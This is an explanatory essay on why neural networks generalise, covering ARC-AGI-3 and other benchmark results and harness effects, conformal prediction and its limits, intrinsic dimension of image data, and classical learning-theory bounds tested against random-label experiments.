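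A private test can reduce this problem. Guanghan Ning's Witness benchmark is a set of unpublished interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a statistical tie with two other leading models. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It output the hidden rules of one game built from common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used, and a single game is weak evidence.

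Scores can also fall when familiar kinds of test change. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reports that the scores of Chinese open models dropped by tens of per cent overnight after many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks were added to a leading index of AI capability. Those models may have depended more on familiar tasks, or the new tasks may have been harder for them.

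### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out what to do as well as how to do it. Each environment is a small game with several levels, played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. To keep the games different, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being less than half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too alike. The private games also share few mechanics with the public ones, so practising on the public set should help less.

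The score depends on efficiency. If a person takes 10 actions to finish a level and the model takes 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent, on that level. The official test stops a model after five times as many actions as a person takes, so a model that finished every level just within that limit would score about 4 per cent.

| When in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
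| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent is therefore largely due to how much the model remembers during a game.

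OpenAI had made the same point in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. With two settings that retained and condensed it, the model scored 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. (That is nearly five times 7.8, not triple as in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.) Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are fair, but harnesses built with knowledge of the benchmark are not. In one game from the foundation's early tests, a harness of the second kind raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but in another game the score stayed at 0 with the same harness.

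Even so, the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months is too large to dismiss. Developers may have trained their models on similar games since the format became public, but the private games were designed to differ from the published ones. ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as compact logical statements and used them to plan, which looks more like working out rules than recalling them. It is less clear how far this ability extends beyond games. As Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes, the puzzles are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect, which is not true of treating a patient.

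### Do people generalise better than models?

The claim that humans solve 100 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 environments reflects how the foundation chose the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level on first sight. Many games had six or more successful players, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all.

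In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without a teacher scoring every action, and that what people learn is very robust. Evolution may explain some of this, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and evolution has not had time to prepare us for those. He therefore suspects that people have a better way of learning as well as better starting knowledge.

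Astra's results are evidence against the strongest version of this claim. According to ARC Prize, it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. This was presumably with the Provider Adapter, because a model that efficient could not have scored as low as 62.7 per cent. But the comparison leaves out Astra's training, which used far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the computation between actions. The Standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 each, while people finish most of these games in minutes. A model can therefore learn a new game in few moves but have needed far more data than a person to develop that ability. Sutskever was mainly talking about this earlier learning, which the game scores don't measure.

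### Conformal prediction and a 90 per cent guarantee

Conformal prediction helps show how far to trust a prediction by attaching a range to it, and it works with any model. Suppose a network predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. The hospital checks it on nine patients who were not in the training data and finds errors of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.2 days. For the next patient, the network predicts five days. The hospital adds and subtracts the largest error, 3.2 days, to get a range of 1.8 to 8.2 days.

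That range has a 90 per cent guarantee. If all ten patients come from the same source in random order, each is equally likely to have the largest error, so the newcomer's error exceeds the other nine only one time in ten. With n checked patients, the hospital uses the error ranked 0.9 × (n + 1) from the smallest, rounded up, which for 99 patients is the 90th. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, because its large errors produce wide ranges.

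But the guarantee is only about the average. Suppose 80 per cent of patients are routine cases, whose ranges always contain the true length of stay, and 20 per cent have complications, whose ranges contain it only half the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 per cent, but that figure would mislead a patient with complications. If the proportions are reversed at another hospital, overall coverage falls to 60 per cent.

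The hospital could calibrate the ranges for complicated cases separately, or require coverage in many overlapping groups, as multicalibration does for average predictions. Both solutions require someone to choose the groups. Each group also needs at least nine checked patients before the method can give a finite 90 per cent range, so it cannot give one for a group containing a single patient.

### Why no such guarantee can hold for each individual

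Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, examined whether a guarantee could hold for every individual instead of only on average. An exact guarantee of this kind is impossible without assumptions about the distribution of the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) states the result for features that vary continuously, such as blood pressure, where any method that meets the guarantee for every possible distribution must give an uninformative prediction set.

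The reason is a version of the empty cell from the first section. Suppose people whose features are very close to one patient's make up one in a million of the population. A sample of 10,000 records has about a 99 per cent chance of containing none of them. The records would then look the same whether these people stayed in hospital for five days or for 500, so a method that guarantees 90 per cent coverage for each of them has to allow for both. The same argument applies to any other length of stay, so the range has to include every possible length.

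Weakening the guarantee helps only partly. Suppose we require 90 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Ranges that miss only 1 per cent of people overall will meet this requirement, because even if every miss fell within one such group, the misses would affect at most a tenth of its members. But ranges with 99 per cent coverage can be much wider than ranges with 90 per cent coverage, and smaller groups would need even wider ones.

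Predicting a median instead of an individual outcome doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose a hospital wants to know only the median stay among people with exactly the patient's features. With 1,000 such people in its records, the median would be much easier to estimate than one person's stay. But a unique individual has no repeats, and *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, estimating this median is as hard as predicting the outcome itself.

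None of this makes useful individual predictions impossible. If very similar patients have similar outcomes, the records of neighbours can narrow the range. But that is an assumption about the world, and the guarantee for the individual is only as good as the assumption. (The no-free-lunch theorems set a related limit on learning without assumptions.)

### Can a model tell when it is out of its depth?

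A network can become more confident as cases move further from its training data, so its own probability is not a reliable warning of failure. Suppose a model's log-odds for a disease equal a blood measurement, which ranged from −3 to 3 in the training data. At 3, the model gives a 95 per cent probability. For a patient with a reading of 10, it gives 99.995 per cent, even though it was trained on no patients with readings that high.

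A hospital could flag patients whose features are far from those in the training data, which would catch the reading of 10. But with 1,000 features, even the nearest records are usually far away, so the hospital could flag patients for differences that don't matter. Flagging by distance also can't detect a new treatment that changes the outcomes of patients with familiar features.

Disagreement between several trained models can also reveal that a prediction depends on chance differences in training, but it can't reveal a mistake that the training procedure produces consistently. In the wristband example, models with weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, and 0 and 2 would give three different answers for a patient without a wristband, which would alert the hospital. But fifty models trained by gradient descent from weights near zero would all end near 1 and 1 and give the same wrong answer.

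Language models can also decline to answer, and they differ widely in how often they do so when they should. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same score on its index of general capability. But Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 15 per cent for Argon, the lowest among leading models, and 54 per cent for Astra. If the rate is defined as in the company's 2025 tests, then out of every 100 questions each model failed to answer correctly, Argon answered 15 wrongly and Astra 54, and they mostly declined the rest.

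General capability evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can detect the limits of its knowledge. Argon's low rate is encouraging for factual questions, where a model may have some signal that it lacks the answer. It is weaker evidence about predictions under distribution shift, because a patient from a changed population can look just like the patients in the training data.

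## What must the data be like for generalisation to be possible?

Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee good predictions for every individual, and we cannot even claim that one learner will do better than another on new cases. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that if every way of labelling the unseen cases is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on them.

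### Two empty cells

Suppose a learner has trained on any set of records and must predict yes or no for two people, each in a cell with no records. Their outcomes have four possible combinations.

| Actual outcomes | Learner predicts yes, yes | Learner predicts yes, no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 2 correct | 1 correct |
| Yes, no | 1 correct | 2 correct |
| No, yes | 1 correct | 0 correct |
| No, no | 0 correct | 1 correct |
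| Average | 1 correct | 1 correct |

The other two possible predictions also average one correct answer. With k unseen people there are 2ᵏ possible sets of outcomes, and the learner's prediction for each person is correct in exactly half of them. Every learner therefore averages 50 per cent correct, including one that trains a large network and then predicts the opposite of its output.

If all sets of outcomes are equally likely, each outcome is in effect a separate coin toss, and the records contain no information about it. Even after a million 1s, the next number would be as likely to be 0 as 1, an example from *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023). So when a network predicts well, part of the reason is that the outcomes follow a pattern that its inductive bias happens to suit.

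David Hume asked in the eighteenth century how we can justify expecting past patterns to continue without already assuming that they will. The theorem puts his problem in mathematical form. Finding patterns in every dataset so far doesn't solve it, because expecting patterns in the next one relies on the same assumption.

### Simple data and simple predictions

Goldblum and colleagues reply that real data look nothing like coin tosses. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A string of a million 1s has a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most about one string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Yet Goldblum and colleagues compressed a dataset of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, and a shuffled copy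 only to 837 megabytes.

Outcomes can be predicted only if they are simple to describe once we know the features. A model can compress outcomes, because recording one to which it gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Without a model, listing 100,000 yes-or-no outcomes, half of them yes, takes 100,000 bits. A model that is always 90 per cent confident, and right nine times in ten, needs an average of 0.47 bits for each, or 47,000 in total. Reconstructing the outcomes also requires the model, so it saves space only if its own description takes less than 53,000 bits. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks saved space, even with their own descriptions counted, on most of the tables and image collections tried.

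They looked for the same preference in networks. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays, into images with one feature per pixel, and trained a network designed for photographs on them. The network predicted new cases well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, but even untrained networks favour simple sequences.

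This is strong evidence against the coin-toss assumption, though few people held it. It is weaker evidence about how predictable the world is, because people tend to collect datasets in which they expect the features to predict the outcome. But in the Fragile Families Challenge, thousands of variables per family hardly helped to predict who would lose a job.

Simplicity isn't sufficient either, because it must be of a kind that training can find. For example, if the outcome is yes whenever a person has an odd number of features, a one-line program can compute it, but any incomplete set of the features gives no clue to the answer. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) notes that gradient-based training can't learn this rule efficiently.

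### The curse of dimensionality

One possible condition is that similar cases have similar outcomes. This helps only if the records contain cases similar to the new one, and in high dimensions they rarely do. If P cases fill a space of d features evenly, the distance between neighbours is roughly P^(−1/d) of each feature's range. With ten million cases, that is 0.0003 in two dimensions, 0.2 in ten and 0.72 in fifty. Bringing neighbours within a tenth of the range takes 100 cases in two dimensions, ten billion in ten and 10⁵⁰ in fifty. This exponential growth in the number of cases needed is called the curse of dimensionality.

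Cagnetta and colleagues apply the argument to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They take its effective dimension to be about 50 and its size to be about ten million images. They compare the number of images with e⁵⁰, which is about 5 × 10²¹ (they round it to 10²⁰). Networks learn to classify these photographs anyway, so the task must have structure that a generic function of 50 variables lacks. Smoothness could be part of that structure, since very smooth functions need fewer examples, but at this dimension the function would have to be implausibly smooth.

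### How many dimensions do images have?

Data can have many features that don't vary independently. A photograph of a cup on a turntable has thousands of pixel values, but if only the cup's angle changes between photographs, that one number determines them all. The intrinsic dimension of the data is the number of coordinates needed to describe how cases vary locally.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between neighbours. The number of cases within a distance r grows like r^d, so in high dimensions the nearest few neighbours are almost equally far away. If T_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at one point is

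d ≈ 1 / [average of ln(T_k / T_j) for j = 1 to k − 1].

Distances of 8, 9 and 10 give a dimension of about 6, while 9.7, 9.8 and 10 give about 39. To check the method, Pope and colleagues applied it to pictures from an image generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten.

*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) estimates the number of independent directions in which real images vary. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Close to the surface on which real images lie, the network's corrections point straight back to the surface. The method adds slight noise to an image many times and counts the independent directions of the corrections. The remaining directions are the ones in which real images vary. On artificial spheres with 10 and 50 dimensions, the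 method gave estimates of 11 and 51, but it can go wrong if the network is imperfect or the noise is too large.

A third approach combines distances with the angles between neighbours, because distance-based estimates tend to be too low and angle-based ones too high. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, tried four versions of it on single classes of images.

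| Images | Pixel values | From distances | From distances and angles | From diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 | 14–20 | 66–152 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13–26 | 16–34 | – |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 21–59 | – |

All the estimates are far below the number of pixel values, but some differ from each other by a factor of ten or more. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the lowest diffusion estimate for MNIST is for the digit 1 and the highest is for the digit 9, and that the method of Pope and colleagues severely underestimates the dimension. Preprocessing also changes the estimates. Two of Huang and colleagues' versions gave 25 and 45 for photographs of koalas, but both gave about 70 after the contrast was evened out. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under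 the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) adds that the dimension varies so much between classes that a single figure for a whole dataset may not mean much.

Experiments show that intrinsic dimension affects learning. When Pope and colleagues raised it from 16 to 128 in artificial images, networks needed more examples to reach the same error. Enlarging the images, which adds pixels but no new variation, made almost no difference. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) describes a similar test with image generators trained on 1,000 to 10,000 artificial images. The generators produced much better images when the intrinsic dimension was 10 than when it was 100, and the gap widened slightly as the training set grew.

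But low dimension can't be the whole explanation. Even in 26 dimensions, the lowest estimate by Pope and colleagues for ImageNet, ten million evenly spread cases would be about half the range apart. Cagnetta and colleagues also point out that methods with a fixed kernel can benefit from low dimension, so low dimension doesn't explain why deep networks often outperform them.

### Parts made of parts

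A sentence consists of phrases, which consist of words, and a picture of a face consists of eyes and a mouth, which consist of edges. Cagnetta and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure, the Random Hierarchy Model. Each class can be represented by any of m groups of s high-level features, each of those features by any of m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The network's input is only the bottom level, which has d = s^L features. A computer picks the groups at random, but no group can stand for two different things.

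Networks with two layers needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs to predict much better than chance. Networks with more layers than the task has levels needed only about n·m^L examples, where n is the number of classes. The table gives both totals for eight classes, a vocabulary of eight features at each level, groups of two, and eight spellings for everything.

| Levels | Features in each input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
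|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 32,768 |

Adding a level doubles the number of features, d, and squares the number of possible inputs, but multiplies the number of examples needed by only eight. The number of examples needed therefore grows as the cube of d, which is polynomial rather than exponential.

Deep networks learn which groups of features are synonyms, meaning that they stand for the same thing. If two pairs of features are synonyms, inputs with either pair in a given position are equally likely to belong to a given class. For example, if 30 per cent of inputs with one pair there belong to class 1, so do 30 per cent of inputs with the other. A network that gives both pairs the same internal representation has in effect replaced each pair with a single feature. By repeating this at each layer, it reduces eight features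 to four, then two, then the class.

The formula gives the number of examples at which these correlations become distinguishable from chance. With a vocabulary of v features at each level, a pair's true association with a class typically differs from the average by a relative amount of √(mv/m^L). With P examples, the sampling error is about √(n·m·v/P). The two are equal when P = n·m^L.

Cagnetta and colleagues then rewrote the spellings so that no group at any level was associated with any class. Deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. They also failed to escape the curse of dimensionality in the lazy regime, where the kernel hardly changes. So depth helps if the parts carry some information about the whole and training can change which inputs the network treats as similar.

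In this model, a case can be unique and still consist of familiar parts. In the four-level version, almost every new input is a combination that isn't in the training data, and its nearest neighbour in the raw features may belong to another class. Low dimension and smoothness can't explain the network's success here, because every possible sequence of features occurs and changing one feature can change the class.

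It is harder to say how closely real data resemble the model. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and between 5 and 15 spellings. Under those assumptions, a network would need roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, similar to what modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or spellings, and with four levels the range would be about 6,000 to 500,000. Real words can also have several meanings, which the model excludes. Simon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that data distributions "have defied simple characterization".

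### Symmetry and locality

Designers can also build assumptions about the data into a network. A layer that connects each of 1,024 pixels to each of 1,024 outputs has over a million weights. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch, such as three pixels by three, and uses the same nine weights everywhere. If a cat moves across the picture, the layer's response moves with it, a property mathematicians call equivariance. The network therefore doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each position.

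Small patches also reduce the dimension of the problem. If the outcome is a sum of contributions from separate patches, the number of examples needed depends on the size of a patch, even for a network in the lazy regime. However, such a sum can't represent a face whose eyes and mouth are individually normal but in the wrong places. The hierarchical model can, because it combines neighbouring parts at every level.

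An assumption of this kind helps only when it holds for the data. A digit classifier that ignored rotation would confuse 6 with 9. Goldblum and colleagues therefore recommend flexible networks with mild preferences rather than strict constraints. They cite a finding that transformers, which have no built-in equivariance, can learn to be more equivariant than networks designed to have it.

The preference doesn't have to match the data exactly. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) fitted polynomials with more terms than there were examples to three different functions, and varied how strongly the fit favoured low-degree terms. A wide range of strengths gave a low total error across the three functions.

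### Interpolating between known people

People often describe a network's predictions as interpolation between known cases. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines a new case as an interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, meaning that it equals a weighted average of training cases with no negative weights. With one feature, the hull is the range from the lowest to the highest recorded value. (Interpolation can also mean fitting every training example exactly, which is a different sense of the word.)

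If all features are yes/no, a new person with a unique combination of them is always outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of weighted averages of the people in it. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, an average can equal 1 only if everyone who contributes to it has a 1, and 0 only if they all have a 0. No average can therefore match the new person on every feature, because everyone who contributed to it would need to have exactly the same features as the new person, and no one in the training data has them.

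Continuous features lead to almost the same result, because most of a high-dimensional space is near its edge. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4 per cent of the volume lies in the outer 5 per cent of the radius. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for cases spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, new cases start to fall inside the hull once there are about 2^(d/2)/d training cases. As a rough guide, that is about 50 cases in 20 dimensions and 11 trillion in 100. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that this makes extrapolation necessary even when new cases come from the same source as the training data.

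Low intrinsic dimension doesn't change the result. A circle is one-dimensional, but a new point on it lies outside the polygon that joins the known points, even when it falls between two of them along the curve. Using a network's internal features didn't help much either. When Balestriero and colleagues picked 30 of the 512 features that a trained network computes, only 14 per cent of MNIST test images, 1 per cent of ImageNet images and no CIFAR images were inside the hull.

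Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had looked in the wrong space. He compressed the 128 numbers in a classifier's last hidden layer to between four and eight, with almost no loss of accuracy, and found nearly all the test images inside the hull. This is not very surprising, because by the last layer a network with ten classes needs little more than the information that separates them. With 16 numbers, about half the test images were outside the hull. In most of his tests, errors depended on the distance to the nearest training case, and being inside the hull did not reliably predict them.

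The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Balestriero and colleagues also concluded that the hull is a poor guide to how well a network generalises, and called for better definitions of interpolation. Their result rules out the idea that networks predict for a new person by interpolating between known people in the raw data, but the person may still be close to known cases in the features the network has learned. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise finds test images outside the hull, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

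## Why did learning theory expect large networks to fail on new data?

A network with millions of parameters can fit its training data even if the data contain no pattern that would help predict new cases. This worried statisticians, because a good fit is weak evidence of a pattern if the model could have fitted any data.

### Choosing from many models

Suppose 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. There is a 62 per cent chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, but that person will be right only half the time on later tosses. Training similarly searches a large class of models for one that matches the records, so a low training error may only reflect how large the class is.

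If someone fixes a single model before seeing the records, its training error will very likely be close to its test error. Because training chooses the model afterwards, the classical theory requires the two errors to be close for every model in the class at once, which theorists call uniform convergence. With N models and n independent examples from the same source, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every model satisfies

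|test error − training error| ≤ √[(ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

The table gives this limit for 50,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence. Its last row is for a network with 1,649,402 parameters, each stored in 32 bits.

| Models in the class | Limit on the gap between training and test error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 percentage points |
| 1 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| Every setting of the network's parameters | 1,913 percentage points |

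Two error rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, so the last limit gives no information. Theorists call such a bound vacuous.

The formula includes the number of models but not how complicated each one is. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a small class of complicated models has the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones.

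### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

If parameters can take any value, a class contains infinitely many models, but many of them make the same predictions on the records. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, therefore measures a class by the different sets of labels its models can produce. It is the largest number of cases for which the class contains a matching model for every possible set of yes/no labels.

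A linear classifier with two features can fit every possible assignment of yes and no to three people, but not to four, so its VC dimension is 3. In the third section's example, it couldn't separate the people with exactly one of two features from everyone else. The VC dimension often grows with the number of parameters, but Sterkenburg and colleagues mention a family of sine curves with one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

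A class of yes/no classifiers has uniform convergence for every possible source of data if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

test error ≤ training error + √(VC dimension / n).

If we use the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for the VC dimension, the limit for the network in the table is √(1,649,402 / 50,000) = 5.7, or 570 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 165 million examples.

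Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit coin tosses on the actual records. Replace every outcome with a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the model h in the class that matches these labels best, and average the result over many sets of tosses:

R = E[max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ)].

If the best model typically matches 55 per cent of the tosses and misses 45 per cent, R is 0.10. R is zero for a single fixed model and 1 for a class that can fit any labels. For yes/no predictions, the test error is at most the training error plus R and a small allowance for chance. When R is 1, this bound does not rule out a test error of 100 per cent, even if the training error is zero.

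The usual remedy was to choose a smaller class of models or to use regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions during training. But the theory never proved that a large network would fail. Its guarantees have to cover every possible source of data, and as Sterkenburg and colleagues note, a model without such a guarantee may still do well on the data it is given. Researchers expected large networks to fail because, in statistical experience, models that fitted noisy records perfectly had usually overfitted.

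The classical explanation might still hold if gradient descent can reach only a small part of what a network can represent, because the class of functions it can reach may be simple.

### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by training networks on photographs whose labels had no relation to their content. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane", and kept the training settings the same. They also tried this on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the results without explicit regularisation.

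| Network and data | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

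The small Inception network has 1,649,402 parameters. After training on random labels, all the networks scored about 10 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test and 0.1 per cent on the ImageNet test, which is what guessing would score. Yet they had fitted nearly all the random labels, and this took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. Zhang and colleagues thought that adjusting the settings might have raised the 95.20 per cent training accuracy to 100.

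The networks also fitted the CIFAR-10 training set when the researchers shuffled each image's pixels in a different order or replaced them with random noise. Training error began to fall sooner on these images than on real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of object do.

When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label. Their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels and reached 90 per cent when every label was random. A network can therefore memorise false labels and still learn from the true ones.

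Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with and without three kinds of regularisation. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images, such as crops. The small Inception network's test accuracy was 89.05 per cent with augmentation and weight decay, and 85.75 per cent without them. On ImageNet, accuracy was 77.84 per cent with all three, 72.95 per cent with augmentation alone, and 59.80 per cent with none.

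Regularisation therefore helps, sometimes a lot, but networks can predict far better than chance without it. It also didn't reliably prevent memorisation. Inception V3 fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels on ImageNet even with dropout and weight decay, although weight decay did stop AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10.

### What the experiment rules out

The small Inception network's gap between training and test error was about 14 percentage points with the true labels and 90 with the random ones. Its architecture, parameter count and training settings were the same both times. A bound on the gap that depends only on these must be at least 90 points in both cases, so it can't explain why the gap was 14 points with the true labels.

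This rules out explanations based on the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity of everything the training procedure can fit. It also rules out explanations based on uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the loss on any case. That limit has to hold for any labels, so it is the same for true labels and random ones.

The labels, or the particular solution that training finds, could still help explain why networks generalise. For example, true labels might lead to solutions with smaller weights or wider margins (the margin is how far the score for the correct class exceeds the next-highest score). The experiment shows that networks can memorise, but not that they do so when the labels are true.

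Networks trained on random labels still learn something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) pretrained networks this way and then fine-tuned them on other images. The pretraining sometimes helped with the new task, but under some conditions it hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

### Bounds for the solutions that training finds

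Many theorists responded with bounds based on properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights or how far they had moved from their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. At the rates they measured, ten times as much data reduces the test error by about 63 per cent but makes the bounds nearly five times larger. This problem was less severe when each update used more examples.

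They then constructed problems in which no refinement of this approach can work. In the simplest one, each case has a few features that identify its class and a huge number that are pure noise. A linear classifier starts with weights of zero and takes one gradient step for each training example. Its score for a case is the sum of a signal part and a noise part. The table uses 1,000 noise features per training example and shows scores as positive when they favour the correct class.

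| Case | Signal part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New case | +4 | typically between −1 and +1 | almost always positive |
| Training case | +4 | about +32 | about +36 |
| Training case with its noise reversed | +4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The noise part is large for a training case because the weights include a copy of that case's noise. A new case has unrelated noise, so the classifier misclassifies only about 4 in 100,000 new cases. But if someone reverses the noise in every training case, the classifier misclassifies them all.

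Uniform convergence fails here because positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the reversed dataset was as likely to occur as the original. A bound with 95 per cent confidence can ignore 5 per cent of possible datasets, but it has to ignore the same ones for every classifier. For at least 90 per cent of datasets, neither the dataset nor its reversed version is ignored. The bound must therefore cover a classifier that has almost no test error but gets every example wrong in one of the remaining datasets, a gap of nearly 100 percentage points. This is true even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all of them nearly perfect on new cases.

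Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as they added training points. But when they moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and relabelled it to match, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities around the training points. New cases rarely fall in those irregularities, but a uniform bound has to allow for them.

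This result may not apply to other kinds of bound. The argument uses a dataset on which the error is higher than the test error, which does no harm in practice. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far the test error can exceed the training error, would not have to cover this case. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but say that existing techniques are hard to make one-sided. They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a distribution of networks and look one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples. Their result also doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation, and they suggest exploring other techniques, such as algorithmic stability.

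Another option is to bound the error of a simplified network. In the linear example, removing the noise weights leaves a classifier with few parameters and a useful bound, but this doesn't explain why the original classifier works. An ordinary test set gives a tight bound on a finished network's error because the network is a single fixed model, as in the first row of the earlier table. But the researcher Gintare Karolina Dziugaite told Communications of the ACM that such a measurement, though precise, is "essentially silent" as an explanation.

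### Which measures track generalisation?

A bound can be far too large and still rank networks correctly by test error. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well more than 40 complexity measures do this. They trained 2,187 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with three options for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate. They aimed to stop training at the same loss each time, so that how closely a network fitted its training data wouldn't reveal its test error. With repeated runs and a second dataset, they trained over 10,000 networks in total.

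A measure's score is the share of network pairs it ranked correctly minus the share it ranked wrongly. A positive score means networks with higher complexity tended to have larger gaps between training and test error. The last column averages the scores from comparisons in which only one setting changed.

| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension (from a bound) | −0.25 | −0.15 |
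| Spectral bound (based on how much each layer can stretch its input) | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
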